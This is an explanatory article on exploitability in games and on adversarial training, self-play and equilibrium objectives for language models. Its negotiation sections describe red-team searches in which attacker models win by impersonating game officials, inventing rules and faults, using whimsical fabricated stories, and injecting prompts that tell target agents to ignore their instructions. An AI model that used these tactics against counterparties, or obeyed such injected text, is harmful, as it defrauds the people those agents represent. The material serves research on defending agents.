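# Adversarial training, self-play and equilibrium objectives as remedies for exploitable language models

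## What exploitability is, and why training against opponents might reduce it

Adversarial training, self-play and equilibrium objectives are three ways to train a language model so that opponents find it harder to profit from its habits. Game theorists have long known that a player with a pattern can lose to an opponent who has learned it. Language models now haggle over prices, bid in auctions and act on requests from strangers, who can often gain from knowing how a given model behaves. These opponents also get plenty of practice, because every copy of a model has the same habits and what they learn from one copy may work on the next.

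In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), Foster had six language models play a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Foster used half of each model's choices to find an opponent's best move, then tested that move on the other half. Even when the models could call a random-number generator, the opponent earned roughly 4 to 14 percent more against four of the six than it would have if both players had been flawless.

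### Policies, games and best responses

A policy is the rule, possibly involving chance, by which a player chooses its next action. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software library of games for machine learning, represents a policy as a function π from the state of the game, as the player sees it, to a probability for each legal action. Someone who always opens with the same bid has a deterministic policy, while someone who flips a coin between two bids has a stochastic one, also known as a mixed strategy. For a language model, the state is the text it is given (the instructions, the conversation so far, perhaps a secret reserve price) and the action is its next message. The model's weights and sampling settings determine how likely each message is.

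A game consists of players, the actions open to them, and a payoff for each player at every possible ending. When player 1 follows π₁ and player 2 follows π₂, player 1's average payoff is v₁(π₁, π₂) and player 2's is v₂(π₁, π₂). The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in two-player poker, so that v₁ + v₂ = 0 whatever they do. In a general-sum game the payoffs need not cancel, and both players can gain or both can lose. For example, a buyer and a seller both gain nothing if they fail to agree on a price that would have suited them both. Some general-sum games are social dilemmas, where each player does better by acting selfishly, but all of them are worse off if everyone does so than if no one does.

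A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent:

BR(π₂) = the π₁ that maximises v₁(π₁, π₂)

An opponent is much easier to beat when its strategy is fixed. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability*, the opponent then becomes part of the environment, so finding a best response is an ordinary learning problem with a single learner.

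### From equilibrium to exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing policy alone. With two players, the pair (σ₁, σ₂) is an equilibrium if

v₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ v₁(π₁, σ₂) for every π₁, and v₂(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ v₂(σ₁, π₂) for every π₂

which is to say that each policy is a best response to the other.

In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium policy comes with a guarantee, and the reasoning takes only one step. At equilibrium, player 2 cannot raise its own payoff by switching policy. But player 2's gain would be player 1's loss, so no switch by player 2 can push player 1's payoff down either. Player 1 could publish σ₁ in advance and still collect, on average, at least the equilibrium payoff from anybody. Game theorists call that payoff the value of the game; write it V for player 1, which makes it −V for player 2. The minimax theorem,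 which *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites as the reason these games are comparatively easy to analyse, says that every finite game of this kind has such policies, and that

V = max over π₁ of [min over π₂ of v₁(π₁, π₂)] = min over π₂ of [max over π₁ of v₁(π₁, π₂)]

The step fails in a general-sum game, where player 2 may have a policy that greatly lowers player 1's payoff without raising its own. It also fails with three or more players, because two of them can change policy at once and the definition of equilibrium covers only changes by one. For this reason, Brown and Sandholm (2019) aimed to beat human players at six-player poker rather than to find an equilibrium, and their program Pluribus beat professionals.

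Exploitability is the distance by which a policy misses the guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game it is how far a best-responding opponent can push the policy below the value:

ε(π₁) = V − min over π₂ of v₁(π₁, π₂)

An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability, and every other policy has positive exploitability. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) equivalently defines exploitability as a best-responding opponent's payoff minus what that opponent would get at equilibrium.

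In rock-paper-scissors played for one point a round, the value of the game is 0. Suppose one player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The opponent has three simple replies: always rock, always paper or always scissors.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
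| Scissors | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

Paper is the best response, and no mixture of replies can beat it, because a mixture's payoff is an average of the values in the last column. The rock-heavy player's exploitability is therefore 0.25 per round, or 25 points over a hundred rounds. A player who picks each move a third of the time loses nothing on average, since every reply wins a third of the rounds and loses a third. But uniform play also wins nothing on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. Brown and Sandholm point out that this drawback is smaller in more complex games, because an opponent who makes mistakes does lose to an equilibrium policy.

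Language models are closer to the rock-heavy player. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model told to choose its rock-paper-scissors moves at random still showed biases that ten strong bots could exploit over matches of a hundred games. When the prompt had the model first write out a random string and then compute its move from it, its average score stayed near zero, without any training. This works in rock-paper-scissors because the right proportions are known. In a negotiation, the model isn't given them and must first work out what to randomise over. Foster's six models show the difference. With a random-number generator, all of them followed a stated mix closely, but in the game itself several did not use the generator in many of the decisions where it would have protected them.

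Researchers often report a number for a pair of policies instead of for one. A player's regret is what that player could still gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put, and NashConv is the sum of the regrets:

NashConv(π₁, π₂) = [max over π of v₁(π, π₂) − v₁(π₁, π₂)] + [max over π of v₂(π₁, π) − v₂(π₁, π₂)]

In a zero-sum game, the two subtracted terms cancel and the remainder equals ε(π₁) + ε(π₂). When the rock-heavy player meets a uniform one, the rock-heavy player's regret is 0, since no strategy does better against uniform play. The uniform player's regret is 0.25, since it could gain that much by switching to paper. The uniform player therefore has all the regret, even though the rock-heavy player is the exploitable one. If two rock-heavy players face each other, each has a regret of 0.25, so NashConv is 0.5.

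Papers define exploitability differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Both Timbers and colleagues and Lanctot and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for NashConv itself, then rescales it by the range of the payoffs. The two rock-heavy players would score 0.25 under the first definition and 0.5 under the second, before rescaling.

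### Three ways to train against exploitation

Developers mostly change a language model's policy in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect example outputs and adjust the weights to make similar outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's score with the group average. If the average is 0.4, training makes an output that scored 0.6 more likely and one that scored 0.3 less likely.

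Adversarial training means searching for inputs or opponents that make a model fail, then training the model on them by either route. The search may be a team of people trying tricks, a second language model that writes attacks, or an optimiser. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, give a recipe for the case where the target is slow or costly to query. They recorded GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and other models of that generation choosing between two options a hundred times in a row. They fitted a small neural network to predict each next choice, and trained an adversary by reinforcement learning against the network, which stood in for the real model. Then they let the adversary loose on the model itself. All it controlled was when each option paid out, with the same number of payouts for both, and its goal was to steer the model toward one of the two. (They stopped at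 the attack. Adversarial training would go on to retrain the models on what the adversary did.)

In self-play, the model plays games against current or earlier copies of itself and learns from the results, so it needs no separate attacker. An equilibrium objective rewards the model for strategies close to an equilibrium rather than for winning. In the version that Nie and colleagues tested, the model reads the payoff table of a zero-sum game and writes down a mixed strategy for each side. The reward is 1 minus the rescaled NashConv of that pair, and the model never sees a correct answer. For comparison, they also used SFT, in which the model learned to imitate an equilibrium that a conventional solver had computed for each table.

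### The argument, in four premises

By training a model against opponents, a developer can find and fix its weaknesses before release. The developer attacks the model, trains away the weaknesses found, and repeats the process until the attacks stop working. Anyone who interacts with the model after release should then find little to exploit. This works only if four things are true.

1. Search can find the exploitable behaviour.
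2. Training on what the search found removes that behaviour and does not merely move it.
3. The cycle of search and training converges.
4. The opponents used in training represent the opponents the model meets later.

Computing an exact best response requires a pass through every decision point in the game. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit game, which has about 10¹⁶⁰. Open-ended conversation has at least as many. So in practice the attacker is a learned policy, and its winnings are a lower bound on what an exact best response would win.

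The looseness of the bound depends on the attacker in ways that are hard to predict. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers with reinforcement learning and tree search, and first checked them in small games where the exact answer is available. Against a poorly trained agent, they recovered 93 percent of the true NashConv in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game, and 97 percent in Liar's Dice. In a far larger version of hold'em, the learned attacker found 69 percent of the available profit against a player who always calls, while an older method with hand-written poker knowledge found 99 percent. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker found 99 percent and the older method 65 percent. Each method missed about a third of the profit against one of the players, which could be detected only because the exact answer was known. Failing to find an exploit is therefore weak evidence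 of safety, although finding one does prove that a model is exploitable. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to exploit a frozen GPT-OSS-120B.

Ordinary match results are an even weaker guide to the worst case. The Leduc agent lost 0.72 points a game to a near-equilibrium program that wasn't targeting any particular opponent, but about 2.2 to the attacker trained against it. Exploitability alone is also a blunt measure, because it ignores how hard the weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs. This seems right for language models too, since an attack that takes months of effort is a very different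 problem from one that a user finds by accident.

Suppose the search finds that an opponent who always plays paper beats the rock-heavy player. Reinforcement learning against that opponent shifts the player's choices from rock to scissors. Shifting a twelfth of all its choices lowers its exploitability from 0.25 to about 0.08. But the reward keeps rising as the player throws more scissors, so training can continue past that point. After a shift of a quarter, the player throws scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each. It now wins an average of 0.25 a round against the paper opponent, where it used to lose 0.25, so a developer who tests only against that opponent will report that the weakness is gone. But its exploitability is back to 0.25, because an opponent who always plays rock now wins that much. If training continues to its end, the player throws only scissors and its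 exploitability is 1.

Repeatedly finding an opponent that beats the player and training against it can lead in a circle. If the player always plays scissors, training against a rock opponent moves it to paper, training against a scissors opponent then moves it to rock, and training against a paper opponent returns it to scissors. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain when such a sequence produces lasting improvement. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating and the result of a match depends only on the difference between ratings. If each new agent in such a game beats its predecessor, it also beats all the earlier ones, so the improvements accumulate. In a cyclic game, wins against some agents come with matching losses to others, so the improvements need not accumulate. They prove that the symmetric two-player zero-sum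 games they study split into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and remark that few games are purely one or the other.

Some methods escape the cycle by responding to many past opponents instead of only the latest. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly computes a best response to the average of the other's past policies, then adds that response to its own average. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the family of methods behind Pluribus, raises the probability of actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. Brown and Sandholm state that in two-player zero-sum games, its average policy over all rounds is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium. The final policy may still cycle, so a developer who trains one network and ships the last checkpoint does not automatically get this benefit.

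The double-oracle algorithm keeps a growing list of policies. At each step it solves for an equilibrium among the policies on the list, then adds a best response to that equilibrium. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) generalises the algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with only rock, the best response is paper. With both on the list, the equilibrium is to always play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no response to it profits. The algorithm always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player game with finitely many strategies, but here it had to list every strategy to get there. That is easy with three strategies, but whether the list stays manageable when the strategies are ways of conducting a conversation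 is an empirical question.

**Representing later opponents.** Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues found that agents that learn together overfit to one another, so they do well against the partners they trained with and poorly against others. The opponent pool is the fixed set of opponents that a developer uses in training or in measuring exploitability, and it can badly mislead. If the pool contains only rock and paper, a player who always throws paper never loses, so its measured exploitability is 0. Its true exploitability is 1, because scissors always beats it. Balduzzi and colleagues make the general point that an agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has yet fully observed. The hard case after release is an adaptive opponent, meaning one optimised against the particular model under test. A fixed list of attacks cannot represent such an opponent, because it is optimised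 to find whatever the pool left out.

### What self-play and an equilibrium objective add

Self-play supplies opponents that improve along with the model. A fixed opponent stops being useful once the learner wins nearly every time, because small changes in the learner's policy no longer affect the result; Balduzzi and colleagues show that under the standard chess-rating formula the training signal fades to almost nothing. A copy of the learner is always evenly matched. *Beyond Reasoning*, a study of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, shows the hoped-for effect. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) the experimenters froze their self-play agent, Solly, at several points in its training and trained new opponents against each frozen version. The opponents earned about 1.0 per round against a version with 10,000 steps behind it and about 0.25 against later ones. (With three players at the table the minimax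 guarantee does not apply, and the lower figure is only what these particular attackers could find.)

Self-play still depends on convergence to an equilibrium to make policies hard to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that self-play provably converges in two-player zero-sum games where both sides see everything, as in chess, but can oscillate in games with hidden information or general-sum payoffs and leave policies that are easy to exploit. Self-play alone also does little to make the training opponents resemble people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) gives an extreme case in which an agent that learned a cooperative game with free communication purely from self-play would almost certainly not learn to speak English.

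An equilibrium objective does not depend on a particular opponent. The formula for ε(π₁) takes the minimum over every possible opponent, so in a two-player zero-sum game a policy that brings it to zero is safe even against opponents that were not included in training. *ApproxED* (2023) proves that exploitability is convex in two-player constant-sum matrix games, which are games described by a single payoff table in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Because of this convexity, a method that keeps reducing exploitability cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one. However, the proof concerns the probabilities in a mixed strategy, and a language model's probabilities depend on its weights in a far more complicated way.

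Outside small games, researchers must estimate the minimum over opponents, again using learned attackers or an opponent pool, so the measurement still depends on which opponents they use. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues raise another problem, which would remain even with exact best responses. A policy trained only against equilibrium play gets no practice in situations that equilibrium play never reaches, and a clumsy or eccentric opponent can create those situations on the first move. Their algorithm therefore gives every policy in the pool, including the bad ones, some minimum chance of appearing as the opponent.

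## Negotiating agents against counterparties that search for profit

Negotiation makes exploitation easy to measure, because the loss from a bad deal can be expressed as a number. It was also one of the first settings where researchers saw language models lose to tricks. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) introduced a testing platform called NegotiationArena and showed that agents earned significantly more when they insulted the other side or pretended to be desperate.

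Tests like this usually start with a list of tactics that somebody thought of. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* simulated a market in which 100 customer agents bought food and home improvements from 300 business agents. Some businesses cheated with fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or prompt injection, which is text that poses as an instruction to the agent reading it. Prompt injection diverted every payment to the cheating business when GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B did the buying, but Claude Sonnet resisted all the listed tactics.

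But nearly all the models tended to accept the first proposal that arrived, a habit the list did not cover. Claude Sonnet did so 93 percent of the time and GPT-4o every time. A business that knows this can usually get Claude Sonnet to accept its proposal by answering first, without having to lie.

### An attacker that keeps whatever pays

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, replaced the list with a search. Their attacker is GPT-5.2 with a prompt, and only the prompt changes. It starts from plain instructions to maximise its own payoff. In each round the procedure generates three variants of every prompt it has kept, plays each variant against the target for several games, ranks the variants by the attacker's average profit, and keeps the best four. After five rounds it has tried at most about sixty prompts and returns the most profitable one. The procedure adapts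 Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method for finding jailbreaks automatically, but drops the language model that would normally grade each attempt. Nobody tells the attacker what an attack looks like. The target stays fixed throughout, so the result approximates a best response from among the things that a prompt can make GPT-5.2 do. (Other researchers have trained an attacker's weights instead, including those of a small agent that learned to exploit GPT-5 nano.)

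Six models served as targets in four games. Players alternate for at most ten turns, and on each turn a player can send a free-form message, make a formal move such as an offer, or do both. In ultimatum bargaining, the game that Wang and colleagues report most fully, two players divide 100 and each has a private cost of 30. If they fail to agree, both get nothing and pay nothing.

A player whose share is a therefore has a surplus of a − 30. The shares add up to 100, so after any deal the two surpluses add up to 100 − 60 = 40. If the attacker's surplus is above 40, the target's must be below 0, and the target would have done better to refuse. Exploitability in the strict sense does not apply to bargaining, because bargaining is a general-sum game. But a player can guarantee a surplus of 0 by refusing every deal, and checking whether a player got less than that does not require computing an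 equilibrium.

The table gives the average surplus per game. Its last column belongs to the repair that Wang and colleagues tried afterwards.

| Target | Attacker before search | Attacker after search | Target, original prompt | Target, repaired prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
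| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

Before the search, the attacker got about half of the available 40 from every target. Afterwards it averaged 65 against GPT-OSS-120B, a split of 95 to 5 that left the target with a loss of 25 after covering its cost. Ordinary ultimatum game tests give little reason to expect this. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews several studies in which language models turned down low offers, as people do, unless the prompt told them to act as pure profit maximisers. Wang and colleagues did tell their targets to maximise their payoff, but a pure maximiser would still have refused 5 because it was less than the target's cost.

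GPT-5.2 did worse than Kimi-K2, even though the attacker's average against it, 39.1, is just under the threshold of 40. The two averages for GPT-5.2 add up to 26. A deal contributes 40 to that sum and a refusal contributes 0, so if both averages describe the same games, about 13 of the 20 games ended in a deal, and GPT-5.2 lost about 20 in each deal. The 95 percent confidence interval around the attacker's 39.1 runs from about 25 to 53, which is close to what thirteen deals at 60 and seven refusals would produce, although the paper prints this interval as though it belonged to the gain from searching. The averages for each of the other five targets add up to exactly 40, so those targets never refused. GPT-5.2 was better at refusing, but the deals it accepted were as bad as those accepted by much weaker models.

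The results were similar in the other games. In bilateral trade, the attacker tried to buy an item that was worth 80 to it and cost the seller 40. Five of the six sellers lost money on average, and GPT-OSS-120B sold for about 20. GPT-5.2 was the exception, but the buyer's surplus against it still rose from about 18 to 37. In the provision-point game, two players can jointly fund a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each, and they get their money back if the contributions fall short. The attacker contributed nothing in any of its games against GPT-OSS-120B, which paid the full 100 every time. In the first-price auction, two bidders who each valued an item at 30 submitted sealed bids, and the higher bidder won and paid its bid. The attacker's average surplus against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 12 to 29, so it was winning with bids of about 1.

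Wang and colleagues sorted the attacker's messages into 21 groups. Some contain ordinary hard bargaining, such as an extreme opening offer, repeated questions about the lowest acceptable price, or small concessions that invite larger ones in return. Others are deceptive, with the attacker posing as an official running the game, inventing technical faults or scoring rules, or threatening penalties for further haggling.

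In about a third of the groups that Wang and colleagues report, either the example message tells the target to disregard its instructions or they label the group as prompt injection. This makes their claim that the attacker does not rely mainly on jailbreaks or prompt injection less clear-cut. Some of the profit therefore comes from attacks that developers already train agents to resist, and some comes from bad bargaining. A second search, with an attacker limited to truthful messages, would show how much comes from each. The result would also matter commercially, because many counterparties that would never impersonate an auditor will readily make an extreme opening offer.

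### Rules distilled from the losses

Wang and colleagues used the same games to try to repair the target. They picked out the episodes in which the target had ended below zero (or, in the auction, the attacker had earned at least 25) and had the target model summarise its recurring mistakes in them as a short list of rules. They then put the rules at the top of the target's prompt and changed nothing else.

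All six targets went from an average loss to an average profit in ultimatum bargaining. GPT-OSS-120B's average rose from −25 to 7 and GPT-5.2's from −13.1 to 9.3. Average surplus also became positive in bilateral trade and the provision-point game, and in the auction the attacker no longer earned 25 or more in any episode.

The repaired targets still did poorly compared with an even split, which would have given them 20. MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 1.55. The models seem to have learned from the rules when to refuse more than how to get a good price. Preventing losses is also the part of the problem that least needs a language model, because an owner who knows the walk-away point can use a few lines of ordinary code to block any deal below it, whatever the other side writes. But even with that protection, an attacker could take nearly the whole 40.

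A larger doubt is that Wang and colleagues tested the repaired targets against the same attacker that had produced the episodes. Such a test can miss a new weakness, as it would for the rock-paper-scissors player who trained against paper. A better test would run the search again from the start against each repaired target. Wang and colleagues make only preliminary remarks about this and give no figures. They write that the repaired targets still do well against newly optimised attackers in most settings, but that a minority need further rounds of attack and repair, which they describe as a direction for future work.

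Wang and colleagues also did not change any weights, so their method takes less compute than adversarial training, to which it is related. But the rules are text in the model's context, as are the attacker's messages, and several of those messages succeeded by telling the target to ignore its other instructions. Retraining would partly avoid this problem, and Wang and colleagues suggest supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the same episodes as a next step.

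### Thirty thousand strange tactics

A search that starts from a sensible prompt and keeps what works may never reach more unusual tactics. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) set out to find them. When they prompted language models for adversarial negotiating tactics, they got textbook ones. So they took 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from game theory to ancient trade routes, and had a model turn each one into about a dozen bargaining tactics, for a total of roughly 30,000. A typical tactic surrounds a low offer with an invented treaty, a made-up emergency, an elaborate role-play or a pseudo-technical limit on what the buyer can pay.

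Huang and colleagues tested the tactics in a very small market. The seller had ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. Both would gain at any price between $4 and $8, and they had five turns to agree on one. The researchers counted a loss whenever the seller accepted less than $4 a bean. The buyer was always GPT-5 (GPT-5.1, according to a note in the post), prompted with one of the tactics.

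Huang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash made a loss in 0.2 percent of its negotiations as a seller, GPT-5 in 0.5 percent and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1 percent. When GPT-5 played 1,000 games against itself with no special tactics, neither side made a loss.

Zero losses in 1,000 games are compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 0.3 percent, so the tactics probably did make GPT-5 worse, though not by much. The comparison is less informative about Qwen3-4B, because GPT-5 played both sides of the ordinary games. A seller as small as Qwen3-4B may sometimes sell below cost even to a conventional buyer. Huang and colleagues describe the tactics as consistently compromising even frontier models. That is strong language for one loss in 200, but they are right that such a rate would be serious for an agent that spends its owner's money all day.

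They hypothesize that this weakness comes from training. The text that models first learn from records what fools people, the human judgments used in later training reflect what people regard as a threat, and human testers try only the attacks they can imagine. A model trained this way could resist tactics that work on humans but remain vulnerable to ones that humans would find ridiculous. Given a strange story, a helpful model would try to make sense of it and end up bargaining as if it were true.

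In support, Huang and colleagues observed that their sellers handled extreme opening offers, staged concessions and appeals to authority well, sometimes naming the tactic in their reasoning. But no human sellers took part, so the claim that people would dismiss the whimsical tactics rests on the researchers' judgment, though it is plausible for most of the examples. A direct test would compare tactics that are equally new to the model and differ only in whether they work on people, since a tactic might succeed only because the model has not seen it before.

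Wang and colleagues' results also complicate the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues' sellers resisted anchoring and false authority, but these familiar tactics are prominent among those that made money for Wang and colleagues' optimised attacker, including against GPT-5.2. The games may differ too much to compare, or models may have learned to resist the standard version of a familiar tactic but not a version tuned against them over dozens of attempts. In the second case, training data that contains a tactic gives less protection than the hypothesis implies.

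### What search and variety each reveal

Huang and colleagues report a loss rate of 0.5 percent, averaged over a huge collection of attacks, most of which a real opponent would discard after one try. GPT-5.2 accepted bad deals in about two games out of three when Wang and colleagues used the best attack they found for each target. This difference in what they measured accounts for much of the gap between the two results.

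An average loss rate doesn't show whether an opponent can win reliably. If GPT-5 loses in 0.5 percent of negotiations, one tactic in 200 might work every time, or every tactic might work once in 200 tries. In the first case, an opponent who finds the right tactic can use it in every later deal. In the second, no tactic works better than another, and the owner can budget for a small, steady loss. Repeating the successful tactics many times would show which case is closer to the truth.

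A search has the opposite weakness, because it can run out of new attacks to try. All sixty of its prompts derive from the same few earlier prompts, and GPT-5.2 plays the attacker against every target. A single attacker model can miss many successful attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark in which language models attack agents over several rounds and adjust as they go, three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone.

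The same benchmark shows why a single overall rate describes a target poorly. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3 percent of cases and against GPT-5.4 in 11.1 percent, a difference too small to show that either model is more resistant. In one of the 21 scenarios, however, attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and 7 percent against GPT-5.4, and an opponent who can choose the situation will use that scenario against Opus.

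A developer could combine the methods, for example by starting several profit searches from the Wikipedia tactics that caused losses. The tactics would provide unusual starting points, and the searches would show how much an opponent could gain from each one.

### Bad deals that nobody counts as losses

By Huang and colleagues' criterion, a seller that sells its beans for $4.01 has not made a loss, even though it has given nearly all of the surplus to the buyer. The same group's follow-up, Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), scores how much of the available surplus an agent secures for its owner, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.

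GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each acted as a buyer and as a calendar assistant, always against Gemini 3 Flash. As buyers, they almost always closed the deal, but they scored at or near zero, meaning they paid about the highest price their owner would have accepted. This happened even when the counterparty had no manipulative instructions. GPT-4.1 made little effort to get a better price. The other three gathered information and made counter-offers in roughly 90 percent of the tasks and still got poor prices, so lack of effort does not fully explain the results.

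Extra instructions to consult every source and push for the owner's interests raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in buying, but barely affected GPT-4.1's. When Microsoft Research introduced hostile counterparties, some with hand-written strategies and some with whimsical ones, scheduling scores fell substantially for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one that often refused to deal with them. Buying scores barely changed because they were already near the minimum.

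Owners may not notice when an agent gets them a worse price. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) cites field pilots by Anthropic in which agents traded on behalf of employees. The quality of the model affected the prices, but the employees did not notice the difference.

Another way to judge a deal is to compare it with an equilibrium. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper, does this for auctions, markets and public goods games that are simple enough to solve exactly. It also tests LLM agents against rational and adversarial opponents. The agents departed systematically from equilibrium. They conceded too much, were swayed by anchoring and pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games. The paper proposes adversarial training and self-play as remedies.

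Wang and colleagues' auction gives a rough idea of the size of such departures from equilibrium. If both bidders knew that the item was worth 30 to the other, equilibrium bidding would push the price up to 30 and leave the winner with no profit. The attacker earned between 4 and 14 even before any search. The comparison is loose because the bidders did not know each other's valuations.

In bargaining, a comparison with equilibrium is less informative because there are many equilibria. When a project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of two players, any contributions that total exactly 100, with neither above 70, form a Nash equilibrium, since paying less would sink the project and paying more would waste money. Wang and colleagues' attacker raised its average surplus against GPT-5.2 in this game from 16.5 to 31.3. It could have done so by paying about 39 and leaving GPT-5.2 to pay 61, which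 is also an equilibrium, just like an even split. A test based on equilibrium would catch a model that pays 100 for something worth 70 to it, but could easily miss one that always gets the worse half of a legitimate deal.

### Better procedures and retrained negotiators

Newer models still behave this way. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on nine simulated websites that favoured certain products. The sites used sponsored placement, slanted rankings, charges that appear late in the purchase and other common commercial practices, but stated no false facts about the products. Each task had exactly one best product, which agents from five model families bought 78.6 percent of the time with these practices switched off and 17.3 percent of the time with them on.

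GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest model tested, fell from 91 to 54 percent at its low reasoning setting. More reasoning helped a lot in small catalogues. But in a catalogue of 2,112 products, even at the high setting it fell from 90 percent to no successes in 50 attempts. Each time, the agent stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought something acceptable, much as the customers in *Magentic Marketplace* took the first proposal. These websites did not adapt to the shopper, so the results don't measure what a searching opponent could add.

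Li and colleagues also compared advice with procedure, which is relevant to the prompt rules that Wang and colleagues used. Carefully written instructions to search widely and verify before buying raised GPT-5.6-Sol from 0 to 13 percent in the large catalogue. A structured procedure raised it to 80 percent. The model had to write down the user's requirements before browsing, and it had a tool for checking whether its search had been thorough enough before it paid. Both versions made the agent work about twice as long, so extra effort cannot explain the gap between them.

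The procedure did little for a weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, which reached only 4 percent with it on tasks from the smaller catalogues. Li and colleagues then trained that model to imitate GPT-5.6-Sol's use of the procedure, first in a separate synthetic environment and then with corrections on laptop purchases. The training carried over to kinds of product the model had not practised on, but its performance there was still poor, at 23 percent.

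Reinforcement learning has produced larger gains in negotiation itself. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained 30-billion-parameter buyer earned an average reward of 0.70 against a seller who begged for a higher price and 0.50 against one who hurled insults. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort earned 0.38 and 0.13 against the same sellers. Against a third seller, who refused almost everything, the trained buyer earned 0.12 and GPT-5.4 about zero. Vulnerability to the kind of emotional pressure that worked in 2024 therefore looks fairly treatable. However, all three sellers followed fixed scripts and did not learn from the buyer's behaviour.

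Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, tested how far such training carries over to other games. They trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on each of six tasks: two games about dividing items, two about prices, a job negotiation and meeting scheduling. The reward depended only on the final outcome. The copies' average score on their own tasks rose from 0.39 before training to 0.62, level with GPT-4.1 and below GPT-5.5's 0.71. In one of the price games, the untrained model almost never opened with a low bid, so reinforcement learning had almost no low opening bids to reward. Hua and colleagues first had to train it on examples with supervised fine-tuning.

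Training carried over mainly between games of the same type. Practising haggling over second-hand goods raised one copy's score in the other price game from 0.17 to 0.49, compared with 0.84 from direct training on that game. Practising scheduling meetings lowered scores in other games, from 0.32 to 0.17 in second-hand haggling and from 0.48 to 0.31 in job negotiation. A developer who trains away one weakness may therefore create another in a different kind of negotiation, even when no opponent exploits the change.

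Such scores also depend heavily on the counterparty. Hua and colleagues adapted their second price game from the buying task in *SocialReasoning-Bench*, and both studies measure the share of the surplus that the buyer keeps. GPT-4.1 scored close to zero in the original and 0.80 in the adaptation, which used different counterparties.

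## Go programs retrained against a known attack

Researchers working on the board game Go have several times trained new attackers against repaired programs. Wang, Politi and colleagues gave no figures for such a test on their repaired bargaining agents. Go also suits the theory better than bargaining does. It is a two-player zero-sum game, so a policy with zero exploitability exists, and its rules determine the winner without a judge. The Go programs had become far stronger than any human through self-play, so if self-play makes a policy hard to exploit, they should have been hard to exploit.

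In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player who fills every empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones captures the group, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, searches possible continuations using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. At 4,096 visits a move, which means it examines roughly that many positions before it moves, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

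### An attacker that amateurs can beat

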